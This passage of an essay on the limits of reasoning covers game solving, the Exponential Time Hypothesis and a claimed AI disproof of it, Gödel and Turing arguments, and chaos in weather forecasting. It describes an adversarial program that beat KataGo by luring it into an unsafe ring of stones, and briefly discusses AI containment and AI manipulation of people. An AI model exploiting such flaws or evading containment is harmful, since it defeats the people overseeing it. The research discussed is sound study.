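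An error could go unnoticed in a program that nobody can run. One possible source is the rule that a repeated position can be a draw, which Shannon left out for simplicity. Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) had to deal with a similar rule when they set out to search checkers exhaustively in *Checkers Is Solved*. Whether a position repeats depends on how the players reached it, so a program that stores one value per position may wrongly record some positions as draws. They had to develop an improved algorithm to prevent this.

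### What real engines took from the perfect player

*Computer Chess and Search* credits Shannon's work as the basis for most early chess programs, and Deep Blue still followed his outline of looking ahead, scoring positions and applying minimax. Alpha-beta pruning, an important addition, skips moves that cannot change the final choice. In Shannon's example, once the program finds that one move guarantees White +1 and that Black can answer an alternative move with a position worth −7, it can ignore Black's other replies to that alternative. With *b* moves available at each turn, a full search to depth *d* examines *b*^*d* positions. Pruning can reduce this to about *b*^(*d*/2) if the program tries the best moves first, which lets it look twice as far ahead with the same computation.

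The perfect player was useful here as a specification. Pruning is correct because it always returns the same answer as the full search, and proving this requires a definition of the full search. But the definition doesn't suggest how to prune or which features of a position to score. Deep Blue's strength also came from special chips that examined up to 200 million positions a second, and from an evaluation function that its designers tuned with grandmasters' help.

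Selective search, which Shannon preferred, did not work well at first. In the 1970s, leading programs did better by examining every move to a fixed depth and then extending the forcing lines, because their selection rules had kept discarding good moves. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a similar lesson in the wider field, where early researchers tried to imitate human thinking and later found that heavy search with little specialised knowledge could work very well.

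Learned engines moved back towards selecting which lines to examine. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, did this with a neural network trained on games against itself. It beat the conventional engine Stockfish in a long match while searching about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network to play blitz chess at grandmaster level without searching, although it learned from positions that Stockfish had evaluated by searching.

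These networks estimate the chance of winning from a position when both players are roughly as strong as the engine. That chance can be anything from 0 to 100%, whereas Shannon's perfect player would compute one of only three values, for a win, a draw or a loss.

The exhaustive search that solves chess in principle also solves Go, once the rules specify how to handle repeated positions. But programmers could not tell from this solution that Go would be much harder in practice, or which methods would work. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Go programs were still weaker than strong amateurs, and programmers had no good way to write rules for scoring a Go position. Progress came from programs that estimated the value of positions by playing out many random games, and later from neural networks. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, nineteen years after Kasparov's defeat.

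Yudkowsky's narrow claim, that a problem with no unbounded solution has no bounded one either, still holds. But someone may find a practical solution before an unbounded one. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king. It followed explicit rules for that ending and needed no theory of how to search the whole game. The history of chess therefore supports using an unbounded solution to test whether one understands a problem, but gives less reason to think that research must start with one.

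### Games with a known ceiling

In a finite game with no hidden information and no chance, perfect play sets an exact limit on how well anyone can play. Shannon imagined two players of unlimited intellect at a chessboard. After a moment's thought, one resigns, or one offers a draw and the other accepts. Two logically omniscient players would have no reason to play the game out.

Some facts about perfect play can be proved without any search. Shannon argued that if the rules of chess allowed a player to pass, White could always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White can play it. If not, White can pass, and Black then faces a mirror image of the position in which White had no winning move, so Black can't win either. The argument relies on the symmetry of the starting position and doesn't identify any good moves.

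Researchers call a game ultra-weakly solved if they know the result of perfect play from the starting position but have no strategy that achieves it. A weak solution includes such a strategy, and a strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and found that perfect play leads to a draw. They began in 1989 and at one point used more than 200 processors. Working backwards, they calculated the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. A forward search from the opening then only had to reach those positions, and could skip most of the positions in between. This search took about 10^14 steps, so solving a game can take far less work than its number of positions suggests.

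Othello is larger, with about 10^28 positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, reports that it is also a draw. He used the engine Edax to evaluate positions ten moves into the game, and selected 2,587 whose predicted results, if confirmed, would prove the draw. He then divided these into about 1.5 billion later positions and solved them with a modified version of Edax, which searched some 1.5 × 10^18 positions. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

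The Japanese article *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024) noted that the result had not yet been peer reviewed or replicated. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, looked at the modified code and approved it in *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), which is helpful but does not independently repeat the calculation. Takizawa has made his program and data public so that others can check them.

Chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, and remains unsolved. But the perfect program can be run once few enough pieces are left, and complete databases cover every position with seven pieces or fewer. *OLIVAW* (2021), a paper on a learning program for Othello, reports that strong conventional programs for that game search exhaustively for the last 20 to 30 moves.

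### How close engines are to perfect play

The best evidence that chess engines are close to perfect is that the leading ones draw nearly all their games from the normal starting position. Organisers of computer tournaments use unbalanced openings to avoid this. The draws fit the common belief that chess is a draw with perfect play, and suggest that better play may gain almost nothing in a match between the best engines.

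But draws are weak evidence about the quality of individual moves. A chess player can make many small errors without losing, and two engines that misjudge the same kind of position will not exploit each other's mistakes in it. The checkers databases show how many moves ahead a win can be hidden. In one position with only ten pieces, proving the win takes a sequence of 279 individual moves.

Go makes improvement easier to see because the usual scoring rules exclude draws. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was stronger than nearly every human player, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it 100 games to none the following year, so the best human play clearly left a great deal of room for improvement. There was much less room in checkers. Marion Tinsley, its greatest champion, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, so no player could have improved much on his results against other people. The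 gap between expert human play and perfect play depends on the game, and superhuman performance alone does not show how much of that gap remains.

Othello is a more direct test, because a proof can show whether the engine was right. The engine Edax was right about all 2,587 positions Takizawa selected, but he chose them to keep the proof small, so they are not a random sample. He also found that Edax took surprisingly long to solve some positions where one side seemed far ahead. He suggested that the engine's estimates may contain large systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games.

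### Opponents who make mistakes

Perfect play guarantees the best result that an equally perfect opponent would allow, but it does not necessarily score best against an opponent who makes mistakes. In Nim with piles of one, two and three matches, the player to move is in a losing position, so a minimax program rates all six of its moves equally. Against an opponent who moves at random, however, some of those moves win more often than others. If the program removes the pile of three, only one of the opponent's three possible moves keeps the win, so the program wins two games in three. If it removes the single match instead, only one of the opponent's five moves is correct, and even after that move the program can leave a position where only one of three moves is correct. It then wins 14 games in 15.

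Babbage realised that his automaton would need a way to choose between equally good moves. He planned to base the choice on the number of games it had already won, for instance playing one move if the number was even and another if it was odd. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a better way to choose. Nine Men's Morris is a board game that ends in a draw with perfect play. The researchers sorted its draws into classes and made their program aim for those in which an opponent would have trouble finding the moves that hold the draw. The program never played a move that worsened its result under perfect play, and its opponent almost always made a mistake and lost.

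A weak solution may offer less than this. The checkers proof doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent blunders, and Takizawa's program isn't guaranteed to exploit a blunder either. Both programs are unbeatable, but a strong imperfect player might score more points in a tournament full of weaker opponents. A chess player who expects a mistake may even benefit from playing a move that a perfect opponent could refute.

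The opposite risk is that a weak player finds a flaw in a strong one's play. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go engine much stronger than any human. Amateurs could easily beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe, then surrounded and captured the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the technique and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based player.

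More search improved KataGo's resistance to the attack only slowly. Even when it examined ten million positions before each move, it lost 72% of its games to the attacking program. A 2024 follow-up study tested three defences, including training on similar attacks, and found that new attacks could defeat all three.

Despite these defeats, KataGo is very strong in the positions that good play produces, because of its training. But a perfect player must choose correctly in every position an opponent can bring about. An engine's average result can therefore be close to perfect even when an opponent can force a much worse one.

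Shannon foresaw a simple version of the problem. A machine that always makes the same move in the same position can lose the same game repeatedly, so he suggested choosing at random between moves that seem nearly equal. This would stop an opponent from replaying a memorised win, but it would not have protected KataGo, which evaluated a whole class of positions incorrectly and would have chosen at random between wrongly scored moves.

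## The Exponential Time Hypothesis: limits from computational complexity

Solving checkers depended on skipping most of the search, and nobody knows how often such savings are possible. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that for one family of logic puzzles the savings are never large enough to avoid exponential growth in solving time. Many results about the limits of computers depended on this hypothesis, and some writers have used similar claims to argue that AI cannot get far beyond human ability. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis.

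### P, NP and 3-SAT

The puzzles are known as 3-SAT. Each one is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. A condition, or clause, joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Here is a small example:

(*a* or *b* or *c*) and (*a* or *b* or not *c*) and (*a* or not *b* or *c*) and (not *a* or not *b* or not *c*).

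Three variables have eight possible settings, and each of these clauses rules out exactly one. The first clause fails only when all three variables are false, and the last only when all three are true. The other four settings satisfy the formula, including the one where *a* is false and the other two variables are true. Adding the four missing clauses would rule out those settings too, making the formula unsatisfiable.

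Anyone who has a solution to a satisfiability problem with 100 variables and 400 clauses can check it by going through the clauses. Finding one by trying every setting of the variables could take 2^100 attempts.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on an input of size *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves on every input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a setting of the variables that satisfies the formula. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

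The table gives running times at a billion steps per second. The second column is for a hypothetical algorithm that would put 3-SAT in P. The third uses the growth rate of the fastest 3-SAT algorithm with a proven bound as of 2025, ignoring smaller factors. The last is for a search through every setting of the variables.

| Variables | *n*³ steps | 1.307^*n* steps | 2^*n* steps |
|---|---|---|---|
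| 20 | 8 microseconds | 0.2 microseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 0.7 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 7 minutes | 4 × 10^13 years |
| 200 | 8 milliseconds | 6 million years | 5 × 10^43 years |

Whether P = NP also affects how close a bounded agent could come to logical omniscience. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, which Aaronson describes, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. If about *n* or *n*² steps were enough, Gödel wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. One could choose an *n* so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no reason to think further about the question. A proof can be checked in polynomial time, so this problem is in NP. If P = NP, some polynomial-time algorithm solves it, although the exponent might be too large for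 the algorithm to be useful.

### Cost and infinity

A finite mind cannot hold the infinitely many consequences of what it knows, but Aaronson argued in 2011 that the gap between polynomial and exponential running time matters more to the omniscience problem. A child who has learned to add can work out any sum she is likely to meet, and it seems fair to say that she knows how to add even though there are infinitely many sums. Factoring one particular thousand-digit number is a finite task, but it may be beyond everyone on Earth.

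One of his examples is the largest known prime, which at the time was 2^43,112,609 − 1. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, so there is a next one, and a simple program would eventually print it. Yet no mathematician would claim to know what it is. The digits of both numbers can be computed in a finite number of steps, but we know a fast method only for the first.

Aaronson compares the gap between polynomial and exponential time to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. He also notes that polynomial time is a stable category, because a polynomial-time program that calls another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time. He admits that the dividing line can mislead, because an algorithm that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps is exponential but in practice would be much faster than one that takes *n*^10,000.

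He seems right about where the difficulty of most mathematical questions lies. But polynomial time is a poor description of any actual reasoner, since a person with ten seconds cannot carry out a million steps, whether a polynomial or an exponential formula produced that number. Polynomial time is more useful for predicting which consequences the reasoner could derive with a better computer.

### Whether people are already universal

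The physicist David Deutsch draws a more optimistic conclusion from the theory of computation in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any mind could. A person with enough paper and time can follow the instructions of any program. On this view, an AI could surpass people only in speed and memory.

This is correct about computability, but if Aaronson is right about the resources computation requires, speed and memory account for most of the difference between a real agent and an omniscient one. A person who carried out one operation a second would need about 30 million years for the 10^15 operations that a single modern AI chip performs in roughly a second. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous technology writer Gwern, gives the example of an ant that might come to understand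 human civilisation if it had galaxies of notebooks and billions of years. No such ant has ever existed, and the understanding would be in the notebooks instead of the ant.

Deutsch could answer that people own computers, which supply the speed and memory, and that understanding an explanation doesn't require performing every step. This answer is good when a short explanation exists, but less convincing for a proof like the one of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician announced in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof takes up about 17 million lines of code.

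### The argument that complexity keeps AI near human level

Other writers accept that machines will be faster but expect the extra speed to make little difference. As Gwern reconstructs their argument, most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-complete or harder, and agents can solve only small instances of them. The best agent will therefore solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can. Slightly larger problems bring slightly larger rewards, which add up to little in the long run.

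The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes at length, applied this reasoning to machines that design their successors. In one version of his model, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, and a team with intelligence 1 can build an AI with intelligence 2. That AI can do twice as much work as the team in the same time. But doubling the work multiplies the resulting intelligence by only the square root of 2, so the next AI has intelligence 2.83. The two after that reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series levels off at 4.

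The height of this ceiling depends on the starting assumption. If the team could build an AI with intelligence 10, the same formula would level off at 100. Complexity theory describes how difficulty grows, for example quadratically or exponentially, and by design omits the constant multiplier that sets the ceiling in Naam's model. The model also keeps computing power fixed, and Gwern objects that a capable agent could acquire more.

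Naam's general claim about diminishing returns is stronger than this calculation. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster can handle ten times as many variables if its algorithm takes *n*³ steps, but only ten more variables if it takes 2^*n* steps. Gwern says that better hardware and code could let an agent solve problems several times larger, which is true for polynomial algorithms but not for exponential ones on large inputs.

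Gwern's other replies concern whether an agent needs to solve those hard problems exactly. One is that NP-completeness describes worst cases. Satisfiability and the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, are intractable in the worst case. But logistics companies still route their vehicles, and researchers have solved travelling salesman problems with as many as 85,900 cities. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL also say that programs often solve satisfiability problems very efficiently in practice, though some practical instances still take exponential time. The reply refutes the premise that most useful tasks are as hard as the worst case. It doesn't help when an adversary tries to pick a hard instance, as people do when they generate encryption keys.

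Another reply is that an approximate answer is often good enough. By 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Proving that a route is the shortest can also take a lot of computation without improving the route. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a route through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Proving that no shorter route existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer.

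Even approximate solutions can be hard to find. Each clause of a 3-SAT formula fails in only one of the eight settings of its three variables, so choosing values at random satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is as hard as solving NP-complete problems exactly, even for formulas that have a solution. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the Unique Games Conjecture implies similar barriers for many other problems. OpenAI had just released a claimed proof of the conjecture. These are also worst-case results, so they don't rule out finding excellent tours of real cities. A more basic difficulty is that some tasks have no useful approximation. A delivery company can use a route that is 0.05% too long, but a mathematical proof with one false step may prove nothing.

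An agent can also change the problem. Warehouse owners put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always locate themselves, and intelligence agencies steal keys or tamper with equipment instead of factoring large numbers. This seems the strongest of Gwern's replies, because it distinguishes achieving a goal from performing any particular computation. Its strength depends on the agent's access, since an AI that cannot reach the warehouse floor or the key has to solve the original problem.

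Finally, Gwern argues that small advantages can compound. Suppose two players start with 100 coins each and bet one coin at a time until one of them has them all. A player who wins 51% of the bets wins all the coins about 98% of the time. This refutes the premise that a slight advantage always has slight consequences. But the calculation assumes that the loser keeps playing and never improves. An advantage also stops compounding in games with a low ceiling, such as checkers, where even a better player can't beat a perfect one.

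None of this gives a reason to expect a ceiling at human level in particular. Gwern quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains just as it limits computers. But a shared limit doesn't show how far below it people are, and to defeat humanity, machines would only need better rules of thumb than evolution gave people.

### The claimed disproof

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. This is a more precise claim than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the hypothesis is false. It could also be false if P ≠ NP, because the time needed to solve 3-SAT could grow faster than any polynomial but slower than any exponential.

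OpenAI announced its disproof on 26 October 2026. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the company said that a model had found it on 16 October and that a check in Lean had succeeded the next day. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a small program, called the kernel, can verify step by step. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that, a few hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a nearly identical disproof, which it said its own model had also found on 16 October and which it had also checked in Lean.

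The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow summarised the result two days later in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a formula has a solution, and even counts the solutions. It works for clauses of any fixed length, so 3-SAT is one case. For *n* variables and *m* clauses, the claimed running time is

(*n* + *m*)^O(1) × 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*),

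where O hides constants that do not depend on *n* or *m*. The first factor is polynomial, so the important part is the exponent of 2. It is *n* multiplied by a fraction, log log *n* / √log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. However small a *c* someone proposes, the fraction eventually falls below it, even after multiplication by the hidden constant. The algorithm then takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps, which the hypothesis says is impossible. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

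The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 when there are 65,536 variables. It does not reach one half until there are 2^256 variables, a number with 78 digits.

GeekWeek cites a published analysis which found that the new method becomes faster than a naive search only at about 10 million variables. At that size the naive search needs 2^10,000,000 steps, a number with about three million digits, so neither method is practical for problems large enough for the new one to be faster.

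The result does not settle P versus NP, because the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time. It also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Translating a travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears, and Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for travelling salesman still take roughly 2^*n* steps. A faster method for all of NP would need a much larger improvement on 3-SAT.

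NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* also points out that the algorithm does not break the encryption now in use. Other AI results might break it. Ya Libnan's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back important findings in cryptography. Any such findings are unpublished and concern different work. In the same article, the cryptographer Nicky Mouha says that even a proof of P = NP, which would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, would not necessarily break it in practice.

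### The state of the review

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT are organising an independent review of the proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the hypothesis, and Williams had long doubted it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. They wrote that their involvement did not certify the proof, and they asked OpenAI for its raw data. Enter.co reports that the company agreed to publish the data and pay for a conference. The reviewers plan open working groups, a human-readable version of the proof, and an online conference before the end of 2026. Williams told reporters that he would have preferred academics to choose the committee, because OpenAI had picked the people who would control the review.

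The review appears to have reached no public verdict by early December. On 3 December, Eurasia Review still described the 3-SAT results as claims.

Even so, the evidence for the disproof is strong. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a follow-up proof that aimed for simplicity instead of the best bound, so the argument does not exist only as machine output. Fortnow had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis "is toast". The agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic is weaker evidence than it might seem, since two similar models could make the same mistake.

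A proof checked in Lean can go wrong in only a few ways. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about any such proof: whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The first question needs particular care for a result about running time, because a definition of "step" that let a program multiply enormous numbers in one step could make a slow algorithm look fast. Specialists can check such a definition much faster than they can understand the whole proof.

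### Ceilings that rest on conjectures

If the disproof is correct, every limit derived from the hypothesis has lost that support. GeekWeek cites an estimate by Anthropic that more than 800 published papers relied on it. Fortnow warns that their conclusions may still be true. One of these conclusions concerned finding *k* people in a network of *n* who all know one another. Checking every group of *k* takes about *n*^*k* steps, and the hypothesis implied that no method could do much better as *k* grows. There may still be no much better method, but researchers would need another reason to believe that.

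The disproof would also weaken a common kind of evidence for computational limits. People believed the hypothesis largely because decades of work had failed to find a faster algorithm. That failure is good evidence about what human researchers can find, weaker evidence about which algorithms exist, and weaker still about what a different kind of researcher will find. The main support for such a conjecture is that people have not got any further, so using it to argue that AI will not get far beyond people partly assumes the conclusion.

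Lower bounds are hard to prove because they must cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. After a journal published a claimed proof that satisfiability requires nearly exhaustive search, Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the proof made an unwarranted assumption about all algorithms for the problem.

AI research has produced new evidence for conjectured limits as well as against them. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the disproof. He raised it to 96% in November, when both companies released proofs of a related conjecture that certain algebraic calculations are hard.

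If the disproof contains an error, the hypothesis becomes an open conjecture again, and results that depend on it would again be conditional. This would do little to support the argument for a human-level ceiling, because the hypothesis concerns the hardest formulas and applies equally to people and machines.

Logical omniscience sets the same limit in either case, because an omniscient agent already knows whether each formula has a solution and whether a fast algorithm exists. The dispute affects only how much of that knowledge a bounded agent could obtain, and the new algorithm adds nothing at 100 variables.

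### Limits that rest on theorems

Some exponential limits do not depend on conjectures. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in a version of chess on an *n*-by-*n* board takes time that grows exponentially with *n*. The result concerns growth as boards get larger, so it does not limit how well a program can play on the ordinary board.

The theorems of Gödel and Turing are more general, and people have used them to argue both that machines can never match humans and that humans can never control machines. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the first of these arguments in 1961, and Roger Penrose later developed it. Lucas argued that for any consistent set of axioms a machine works from, a mathematician can see that some sentence is true even though it cannot be proved from those axioms, so the machine cannot equal the mathematician.

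Hilary Putnam had already given the main reply. The mathematician knows only that the sentence is true if the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. Someone with a separate reason to trust the axioms can conclude that the sentence is true, but a machine can use the same reason if somebody supplies it as another axiom.

Turing's theorem still allows programs that can tell whether many other programs halt. In 2024 an online collaboration finished proving which Turing machines with five states and two symbols halt when started on a blank tape. The longest run that ends takes 47,176,870 steps. Other researchers have designed a machine with fewer than 750 states that halts only if the ZFC axioms contain a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, that machine runs forever, but ZFC cannot prove that it does. For a reasoner that relies on ZFC, the smallest machine whose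 halting it cannot decide therefore has between 6 and 750 states.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could guarantee the containment of a superintelligent machine. Any program that could always tell whether another program would harm people could also solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. The mathematics is sound, but containment does not require deciding whether every program is safe. An operator can refuse to run anything that lacks a proof of safety. This policy will reject some harmless programs, which is a real drawback, but it does not make containment impossible.

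In a 2026 paper, Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan use similar reasoning to prove that an accurate and trusted system cannot have human-level reasoning. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume it is accurate. It has human-level reasoning if it always matches or exceeds human ability.

A simple version of the argument uses a system that takes a program as input and outputs "halts", "runs forever" or "don't know". Someone writes a program *D* that runs the system on *D* itself. If the output is "halts", *D* runs forever. If the output is "runs forever" or "don't know", *D* halts. Either definite answer would be false, so an accurate system has to output "don't know", and *D* then halts. A person who trusts the system can use this reasoning to say correctly that *D* halts, which the system cannot do.

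The proof is valid, but it defines its terms much more strictly than ordinary usage does. A system that makes one mistake in a billion answers is not accurate by its definition, so the theorem places no limit on that system. The proof also requires trust, because the person's argument uses the system's accuracy as a premise. Neither that premise nor any other knowledge would help the system, because its answer changes what *D* does. It could work out that *D* halts if it stays silent, but giving that answer would make *D* run forever.

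The definition of human-level reasoning is the weakest of the three, because a system fails it by doing worse than a person on a single question, even one built from the system itself. People are vulnerable to the same trick. Suppose Alice never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Either answer would be false, so she has to stay silent. A bystander who trusts her can correctly say that she will not answer "no". By this definition, an accurate and trusted person would not have human-level reasoning either.

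## Weather forecasting: limits that more reasoning does not remove

A logically omniscient player needs only the rules to play perfect chess, but a perfect weather forecast also requires the present state of the atmosphere, which nobody can deduce. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that "nothing would be uncertain", in the future or the past, for an intelligence that knew every force in nature and where everything was at one instant, and could analyse all that data.

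Logical omniscience provides only the analysis, so an agent that had it and knew all the laws of physics would still have to observe the atmosphere to learn its current state, just as Alexei has to look at his video game.

### How small errors grow

Forecasters never know the state of the atmosphere exactly, and their errors grow. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches some fixed size. The number of useful days is then

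log₂(largest tolerable error / initial error).

If errors double every day and the tolerable error is 1,000 times the initial one, the forecast lasts about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Each thousandfold improvement in the accuracy of atmospheric measurements adds only about ten more days.

Physicists call a system chaotic if small errors grow exponentially in this way, which can happen even when the laws contain no randomness. Heninger (2023) calculates in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. At that rate, locating the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

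Influences from outside a system also limit how far ahead it can be predicted. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe is enough to make the motion of molecules in a box of gas unpredictable after about fifty collisions. Even a logically omniscient agent could not predict the motion beyond that point without knowing where the electron was.

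### Why the horizon may be finite

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a chaotic system of three equations. A forecaster can predict this system as far ahead as they like if the initial error is small enough. In 1969 he proposed that fluids moving on many scales at once cannot be predicted beyond a certain time, however small the initial error.

Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that errors in the position of a large storm double in about three days, while errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies inside clouds faster still. The small-scale errors spread to larger scales, so each time forecasters add finer detail, they face faster-growing errors and extend the forecast by less.

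Computer models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treat the air in each box as uniform. Palmer imagines a model with perfect observations that can forecast large storms seven days ahead. If errors grow twice as fast each time the boxes halve in width, the first halving adds 3.5 days, the next adds 1.75, and the total range never exceeds 14 days. If the first halving instead added two-thirds of the original seven days, and each later halving added two-thirds as much as the one before, the limit would be 21 days.

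A computer with infinitely small boxes would solve the deterministic equations exactly. Even then, according to Palmer, an infinitely long forecast is possible only if the initial error is exactly zero. With any other error, however small, the finite horizon remains. When he wrote, nobody had proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way. An agent that knew every mathematical truth would know whether they do, but this knowledge would not reduce its initial error.

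### The argument for low ceilings

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos puts a low limit on how well some tasks can be done. They define superintelligence as an agent with unlimited cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such an agent may have little advantage over people at tasks that are very easy, such as noughts and crosses, or too hard for anyone to do well. They put long-range prediction of chaotic systems, such as the weather, in the second group. They say that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the historical climate.

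They qualify this argument. Chaos often leaves the statistics of a system predictable, so a forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year may still know how often it rains in that month. A superintelligence could work out these statistics better than people can. In more complicated cases the statistics themselves change unpredictably, but some patterns can survive, and a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed.

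Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain could make people harder to manipulate, because an AI could not always predict how someone would respond. They present this as a possibility, since researchers do not know how far chaos in single neurons affects behaviour. Their case is much stronger for the weather, where forecasters have measured how errors grow.

### Checking the ten-day figure

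A single forecast today works up to about ten days ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested machine-learning models on the broad pattern of high and low pressure about five kilometres up. They counted a forecast as skilful while the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions was above 0.6. Their own model was skilful for 9.1 days, and the standard version of Pangu-Weather, a leading AI model, for 9.3.

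A forecast that does worse than the historical average can still contain information. If its predicted departures from normal are as large as the real ones, but the correlation between them has fallen to 0.4, its average squared error is 1.2 times that of a forecast that always predicts normal conditions. Multiplying each predicted departure by 0.4 lowers that ratio to 0.84. Averaging many forecasts helps for a similar reason, and one study found that such averages had some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

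With much better measurements, the limit appears to be somewhat longer than ten days. In *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig ran groups of five forecasts from slightly different initial conditions. They shrank the differences in stages to a thousandth of today's typical uncertainty, and timed how long the forecasts took to drift apart by a set amount. In a conventional physics-based model, this time lengthened steadily over the first tenfold reduction. Further reductions added less and less, and the time levelled off at 12 to 13 days. All the runs started from one date, and it was not practical to use the researchers' most detailed model for this test. Other simulations have given limits of about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

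Among the AI models, Pangu-Weather showed no forecasting limit, but GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, showed one at about 15 days on a graphics processor and about 17 days on an ordinary processor. This difference suggests that rounding errors caused GraphCast's limit.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to argue for a much later limit. They repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the initial conditions to reduce the error. For 732 starting times in 2020, fitting to the first 14 days reduced the error at day ten by 86% on average. They fitted another 61 forecasts to 32 days of weather, and these stayed above the 0.6 threshold for 27.5 days.

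This shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for almost a month from suitable initial conditions. But the researchers found those conditions by using the weather GraphCast was supposed to predict, and they have no method for finding them in advance. The adjustments also seem partly to compensate for GraphCast's own faults, because they reduced its error after four days by 62%, while the same adjusted conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error by only 21%.

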